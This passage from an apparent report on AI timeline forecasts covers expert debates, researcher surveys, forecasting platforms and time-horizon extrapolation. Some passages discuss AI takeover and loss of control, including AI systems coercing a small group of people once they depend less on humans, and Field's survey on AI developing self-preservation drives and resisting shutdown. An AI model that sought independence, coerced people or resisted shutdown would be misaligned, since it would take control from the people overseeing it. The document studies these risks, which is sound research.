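Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee is unsure that replacing workers would make an existing factory much faster, but agrees that building more factories would be profitable. Cotra also argues that smarter AI could learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. That depends partly on how much time the AI has. Wiblin notes that many AI chips still run at full capacity six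 to eight years after manufacture. This could give a surviving AI population several years to relearn chipmaking, but it would have to learn to repair a failed power station much sooner.

Chips also depend on many obscure parts and materials, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate the production of these. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together. Lee thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire someone for the rest. For example, a robot fixed to a factory floor does not need legs if a person brings it the parts.

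Lee's most persuasive argument is that companies might never find it worth paying to remove the last 1% of human work. It is persuasive because it does not depend on a permanent technical barrier. It is weaker if an AI system, or the people controlling it, pursued the system's independence for its own sake and would pay more for it than companies would.

Lee allows that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living tissue, such as a finger that heals after a cut. Cotra answers that AI might skip humanoid robots, and that superintelligent systems could instead direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee thinks this could still take decades, so they also disagree about how quickly something far more intelligent than people could invent a radically new technology.

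#### How many people AI still needs

AI could come to depend on far fewer people before it becomes fully self-sufficient. Lee thinks that a decade or more before that, AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. He doubts people would put up with this, and thinks it would require far more than the few thousand people Cotra has in mind. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, for instance, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

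Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still clumsy. Cotra would choose a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants researchers to count and track how many people today's AI population needs, which she guesses is tens of millions. Once that number falls to a few thousand, AI systems trying to take over might need only a small group of volunteers or people they could coerce.

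## What surveys of AI researchers say about the date

Most forecasts of an early or late crossing come from well-known individuals, many of whom have a company or a reputation at stake. Surveys cover a larger and less prominent group. The largest survey is probably AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Its results show what they thought before AI agents could do much useful work.

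### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had about 18,500 working email addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got a 15% response rate.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague for this reason. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the results, found that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Many of the forecasts with the earliest dates come from inside AI companies, so the survey may underrepresent them.

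Everyone who was asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half said how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50, for some milestones). AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

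High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve gives this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. A very similar survey in summer 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060, so it moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 2023 survey gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 2022 survey had put that 50% date at 2164.

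The pooled 50% chance by 2047 is an average, so the typical researcher need not have put the chance near 50%. If half the respondents were certain the milestone would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain it never would, the average would be 50% for every year from 2030 onwards. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

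The form of the question also had a large effect. Respondents who were asked to name years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The organisers do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 17-year gap between these dates is larger than the 13-year shift since 2022. The shift is still probably real, because both surveys used both forms, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave overall.

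### Two similar questions, about seventy years apart

The survey's 50% dates for the task and job milestones are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for jobs, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. The two groups should therefore have held similar views, so the difference probably comes from the questions.

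The organisers say they do not know the cause, but the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a war or a long ban on AI research might have given a later date for jobs. People may also think of physical work when they imagine a job but not when they imagine a task. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

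The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Many chose work like their own, and the most common category was computing and mathematics.

The pooled dates for two single jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, both fall after 2050, which is already later than the date for every task, so the delay does not come only from the word "all". A likely explanation is that people see more obstacles when they picture one surgeon at work than when they consider "every task" in the abstract. Fear of disruption could also have pushed these dates back, but the disruption would have to be very long to account for most of the gap. An experiment could test the first explanation by asking some people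 about surgeons before asking them about all tasks.

Part of the 69-year gap also arises because the pooled chance of full automation rises slowly, from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If that chance were five points higher throughout, the 50% date would be about ten years earlier. The chance of high-level machine intelligence rises about two points a year, so the same change would move its 50% date by only two or three years. But the groups still disagree a great deal about any given year. For 2047, the group asked about high-level machine intelligence gives a 50% chance, while the group asked about full automation gives about 15%, assuming its pooled chance rises evenly between 2037 and 2116.

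### How much the researchers disagreed

AI Impacts notes in a summary that individuals "disagreed a lot" about both milestones. Some said a milestone would never happen, which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. Asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 46% of respondents said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to their forecasts.

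They also disagreed about whether a sudden acceleration would follow. One question was about an argument much like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought this was probably right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

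Other respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Their median chance of a dramatic (for example, tenfold) speed-up in technological progress was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. These medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence had moved. The question does not cover the earlier speed-up that forecasters such as Clark expect, which would begin once AI can do AI research but not yet everything else.

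### Earlier surveys

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces such surveys back to 1972, when a researcher named Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most thought something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away.

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014) asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of this was 2040. Matching a typical human in most professions is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, although both surveys call their milestone high-level machine intelligence.

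Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that this date was too early because the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. He put the same question to 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers. The AI researchers gave a median of 2061 for a 50% chance and 2109 for a 90% chance, and the roboticists gave 2065 and 2118. Readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI also took the survey, and their 50% date was 2039.

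*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* attributes to Walsh a 50% chance by 2062 and a 90% chance by 2220. The later date is more than a century after any date in his survey paper. Walsh's own figure of 2109 also needs some caution, because he got it by interpolating between the questionnaire's options. The last year offered was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

Walsh also describes a 2016 survey in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a more demanding milestone than Walsh's.

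### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the response rate was 10%, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed those from people they had invited by mistake.

| When researchers answered | High-level machine intelligence, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap |
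|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved in the first six years, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half. The newest answers are two years old, so they predate the coding agents that changed many people's minds in late 2025. The organisers also think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues the organisers use to find participants.

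A March 2025 AAAI survey asked 475 researchers a different question, how likely scaling up current approaches was to achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This supports LeCun's view that larger language models will not be enough, but researchers might still find a better method soon.

Some researchers seem to expect a breakthrough soon. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% within three to five. These three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough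 and that it either exists or is at most five years away. Some of those answers may be careless, but it is not contradictory to expect a breakthrough soon.

The median answer in that survey falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the latest AI Impacts date. Part of the difference comes from Cybernews's definition, which requires only a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is also so small that the percentages could easily be wrong by eight points or more, even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random.

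#### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts for numerical forecasts every month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as mapping the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events.

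The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

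The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% date is in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

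These dates are later than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042, even though LEAP leaves out physical work. This is possibly because the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and experts may argue about this for years after a system qualifies. LEAP also requires a product that customers can buy, whereas AI Impacts asks only what is feasible.

LEAP also asked how important AI would be by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity and a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture. They gave an 11% chance to the highest level, which has the rise of humans as its example. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also compare AI to electricity, therefore have a good deal of support on this panel, but the experts put a substantial minority of the probability on something much larger.

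#### Forecasting platforms

*Thousands of AI Authors* reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports a Metaculus median of 2033 in early 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and says traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance. TechBullion's figures need some caution because the article gives the forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040 instead of 2047. Users of both platforms choose to take part and need not know anything about AI research, but they can update their forecasts within days of a new result.

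### What the surveys ask about autonomy

These surveys mostly ask how well and how cheaply AI will do people's work, and rarely ask how far it will act without human direction. The definition of high-level machine intelligence requires "unaided" machines, so people cannot help with the task itself, but they could still choose every task, approve every result and switch the machine off. None of the dates above is a forecast of when AI will form its own end goals or when people will lose the ability to stop it.

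Machines with high-level machine intelligence could do every task, including AI research, so AI research should be automated no later than that milestone, and perhaps much earlier. Someone can therefore expect automated AI research by 2028 and high-level machine intelligence in 2042, but only if they also expect progress in areas such as robotics to remain fairly slow after AI research is automated.

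The 2023 survey included seven tasks that AI would have to complete "without more input from humans", most of them from a one-sentence description. The forecasts for these tasks are the survey's closest estimate of when AI will cross the least demanding autonomy threshold, which is finishing long tasks unsupervised.

| Task for an AI working alone | Date by which researchers gave it at least a 50% chance |
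|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments | 2028 |
| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | 2028 |
| Find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2042 |
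| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

The question about the job of AI researcher is the nearest to Clark's Rubicon. The pooled date, after 2050, is decades later than those given by Clark and the AI Futures Project, so here the disagreement is about more than definitions. But the answers were unstable. Among people who named years, the date moved about 22 years closer between 2022 and 2023, far more than for truck drivers, surgeons or salespeople. Respondents also skipped this question more often than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

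Respondents also answered questions about how AI might behave in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is independence in choosing means rather than end goals. Of the eleven traits listed, respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only one with a median below an even chance.

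AI Impacts asked researchers two questions about catastrophe that bear on loss of control, though neither was about the date. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, but mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Portfolio.hu reports that the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10% by December 2024.

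The Cybernews survey asked directly about recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% of the researchers said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% said it would take between three and 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. Almost half thought it had happened or would happen by late 2028. The wording of the question limits how far this supports the early forecasts, because "helping" and "little" are vague enough to fit both the loose sense of the term, which AI already meets, and Clark's stricter one.

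*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes LEAP's spring 2026 round of questions on how AI might speed up its own development. LEAP used METR's time horizon to ask when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2030 among experts, by 2028 among superforecasters, and by 2037 among the public. The time horizon measures ability, so these forecasts do not cover how independently AI will work in use.

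## Why the forecasts differ, and how well past ones have done

Two people can give dates as far apart as 2027 and 2116 because they disagree about AI, answered different questions, or calculated their dates differently. Some comparisons change only one of these at a time, which gives a rough idea of how many years each can explain. Forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers also adds to the spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it accounted for about half the variation in experts' forecasts, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

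### Milestones, wording and respondents

Changing the milestone matters most for short forecasts, which Cotra warns it can double or triple. On Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AI research will reach adequacy, where AI can make some progress without people, within about two years. Parity might take another two years, and supremacy one more. Her forecast for when AI will automate AI research could therefore be two, four or five years, depending on the milestone. Three extra years would hardly change the forecast of someone who expects adequacy in 40 years.

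Other milestones can be much further apart. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, lists several that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including a visible AI takeover, the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. In the same post, he quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who finds the phrase "no longer in control" confusing because some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others use it to mean something like gradual disempowerment.

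The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the milestone stays the same. The clearest examples are the gaps of 17 and 69 years between answers to similar questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Gaps this large suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast before they read the question. They are a good reason to distrust any single survey date, but they explain much less of the disagreement between full-time forecasters who define their terms carefully.

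The choice of respondents matters too. On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was nine years later than the superforecasters'. Forecasters also influence one another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes a history of Eli Lifland's forecasts. In 2021 Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060, partly because Lifland suspected that people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to go into AI safety. In mid-2024 the median moved from 2038 to 2035, and Lifland thinks this was at least partly due to spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. Their influence could have come from social pressure or from good arguments.

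### What the growth rate can explain

Suppose the best AI had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, a little above the 12 hours Clark gives for Claude Opus 4.6. One person might call AI autonomous once it can do a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work. That task is 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times. Another person might require a 200,000-hour task, a year's work for a hundred people. The horizon would then have to double between 13 and 14 times.

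They may also disagree about how long a doubling takes. METR's early estimate was seven months, and in April 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* raised the question of whether it might be shorter. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate as four months.

| Task the AI must complete | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
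|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 200,000 hours | 13.6 | 54 months (September 2030) | 95 months (February 2034) |

The earliest and latest dates are less than six years apart, even though one definition requires a task a hundred times as long as the other does. For the longer task to be eighty years away, each doubling would have to take almost six years. Someone who expects to wait eighty years must therefore expect the trend to break down, or doubt that the time horizon tracks autonomy, because a stricter definition or a slightly slower trend wouldn't add that much time.

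A constant doubling time is an assumption. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, AI would reach the 200,000-hour task in about 31 months instead of 54, and tasks of any length within 40. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, reaching the 200,000-hour task would take almost nine years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a similar effect. When Kokotajlo switched the model from shrinking doublings to constant ones and kept everything else the same, the date for fully automated coding moved five years later, to 2034.

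The weaker doubt about the measure is that real work is messier than test tasks, so the true horizon is shorter. Redwood Research allowed for this by halving METR's figure, which delays the forecast by one doubling, or four to seven months. Dividing it by a hundred would add only about two to four years. A widening gap between test tasks and real work, which Naam says exists inside OpenAI, would matter more because each doubling of the true horizon would take longer. But even at 14 months per doubling, the 200,000-hour task would be only about 16 years away.

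The strong form of this argument is that some necessary part of the work differs in kind from the tasks in the test, not just in length. Choosing a research direction might be like this, and repairing a power station certainly is. In that case, AI could keep doubling its time horizon without ever crossing the threshold. LeCun's argument about world models and Lee's about robots both take this form. The AI Futures Project accepts a version of the problem in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

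For this reason the project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and full automation at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

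This method has a different weakness in that nobody knows the present uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an April survey. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but probably understated the effect because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 puts the milestone in September 2027, and one of 1.04 puts it in the spring of 2030. People who agree about the milestone and the growth rate can therefore differ by two and a half years if they disagree about the present uplift.

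### How many years bottlenecks add

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares forecasts of the same milestone, a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. In 2025 FutureSearch's forecasters studied the models behind AI 2027 and predicted 2032, while Lifland's median was 2030 and that of another contributor, Nikola Jurkovic, was 2028. FutureSearch attributed its later date to research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives, and government intervention.

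Some of that difference concerns politics. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out government intervention. A forecaster could agree with the project about the technology and still give a later date because they expect governments to slow development.

The project also revised its view of bottlenecks. Its AI 2027 model, run with Lifland's median settings, had given January 2027 for superhuman coding, and the model it published that December gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and also contained a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and the computing power that experiments need added about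 another. The remaining year came from changes to other estimates.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

None of these sources easily explains why two careful forecasters would differ by eighty years, or why one would give a date and another would say "never". The forecasters may have different ideas of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found that certain answers tended to go together.

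Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, and that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for control and self-preservation without anyone intending it. About 37% of respondents agreed that future AI would be a tool without its own goals, and 51% agreed that self-preservation would emerge.

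Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can accept every point on METR's curve and still expect AI never to cross the autonomy threshold, because they would consider even a system that completes a 200,000-hour task a tool. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent will use the same curve to judge how soon the crossing will come. But Field did not ask anyone to predict a date. The question about timing was when people *should* build AGI, and those who wanted it sooner were more likely to see AI as a tool. The closest thing to a forecast was that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but someone who thinks AGI is far away could still disagree with that statement because they worry about distant things.

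Respondents also disagreed about current methods. Only 27% thought existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defines as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated this claim 3.6 on average and academics 2.4. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so their average is not a reliable guide to what safety researchers in general think.

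Field suggests that much scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Aguirre's argument about resisting shutdown, or knew only the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

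The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Being worried could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. To test the effect of reading, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature, but the result suggests that the disagreement has causes other than missing information.

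### The record of past forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on a historical tendency to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and leaves open whether recent survey dates follow the same pattern. If they did, the expected date would move about a year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date has instead moved earlier, from 45 years away in 2016 to about 18 in 2024. The forecasts in the two latest surveys do fall within the 15-to-25-year range, so the next few surveys will be a better test.

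Some early forecasters estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil chose 2029 around the same time, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people were saying then. That may turn out to be right, but Moravec's first date is the only one that has passed, and it was wrong.

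Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and four of those were about what AI would be able to do. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

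| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The four underestimates largely reflect one mistake, because all four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000.

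Prieto (2023) had found a similar pattern in questions that forecasters on Metaculus began answering in 2019. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though that could be chance. The record therefore supports the claim that people have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but it provides much less evidence about whether they underestimated its effects or its independence.

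AI Impacts' respondents also badly misjudged a hard test, giving a date of 2050 for the kind of open mathematical problem that AI has already solved.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the rule. This supports extending METR's curve for a few years, but not for several decades. Many of the tournament's questions were also about things that change slowly, which favours the rule. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to expect a trend to last about as long as it already has.

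No group has a proven record of long-range forecasting. Superforecasters can judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judge events 60 days away, according to research described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but 300 days is a small fraction of the time to 2047. In the tournament, people who were more accurate on short-run questions did not hold systematically different views about long-run risks, so we cannot use their accuracy to decide who is right about those risks. AI forecasters now match superforecasters, but their record also comes from short-run questions.

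### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed often enough to confuse the press. The table gives the date by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The project reconstructed the early entries from old statements, some of which were about slightly different milestones.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
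| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Neither of them had a median of 2027 when they published AI 2027. The scenario's year was closer to a mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 18% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and less to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that the event happens after 2027.

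In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed errors in newspaper coverage of its latest update. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several, including ones in The Guardian and The Independent, exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with a figure close to a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years. These articles also treated the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian article that tportal based on The Independent's, said that the apocalypse might have been postponed and that superintelligence was now due around 2034. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's dates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

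There was a different error in news coverage of the return to 2027. The summary of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, said in November that the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been brought forward by five months. As the article explains further down, five months is how far AI's contribution to research speed was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The forecasts moved much more than that, and Lifland's median for this milestone went from about 2030 to 2027.

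The delay during 2025 came more from fixes to the forecasting model than from news about AI. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier, partly because time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the 80% time horizon he thought full coding automation required from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. METR's report on Anthropic then caused most of the change in November. Kokotajlo had written the previous December that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

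The project deserves some trust for correcting its mistakes in public, but its dates are not precise, as it has acknowledged, and fixing a model can move them by years. In December 2025 Lifland gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2085. FutureSearch, whose forecast of 2032 had looked increasingly good during 2025, moved it only to 2031 in April 2026.

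The project's scenarios have been more accurate about what would happen than about when. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay covered the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judged that it read like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the first four. The blog's author is not neutral, having helped write AI 2027. The project graded AI 2027 itself in August 2026 and found that progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by then, which does not seem to have happened.

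Anthropic's early forecast, made in March 2025, that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research took this to mean a chance of about 50%, and its own estimate was 6%. It proposed counting the prediction as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. That outcome would be only modest evidence for Redwood's judgement, favouring it by about two to one, because Redwood gave it a 94% chance and Anthropic, on Redwood's reading, gave it 50%. If the prediction came true, the evidence would favour Anthropic by about eight to one.

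## Whether measured progress shows a break

Forecasts of a crossing in 2027 assume that AI progress has recently sped up and will keep speeding up. Rising test scores are not enough to show this, because scores also rise when progress is steady. The data would have to show an increase in the rate of progress, and then some sign that the faster progress is causing further acceleration.

### A jump, a faster pace or compounding

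Suppose a company's AI has improved as much in one year as it used to in two. A single jump could explain this, such as a new training method that added a year's worth of progress, after which the old pace resumed. The pace might instead have doubled and stayed there. Or the pace might keep rising because each improvement speeds up the next, as in the model where k is above 1.

| Years of progress at the old pace, after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
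|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump at the start, then the old pace | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A pace that doubles and stays there | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Compounding, with the pace doubling every six to seven months | 0.7 | 2 | 4.4 | 9 |

Of the three histories, only compounding would make AI progress different in kind. All three give the same total after a year. Their half-year totals differ, but companies release models at irregular intervals and every score contains some noise, so the difference may not be obvious until the second year.

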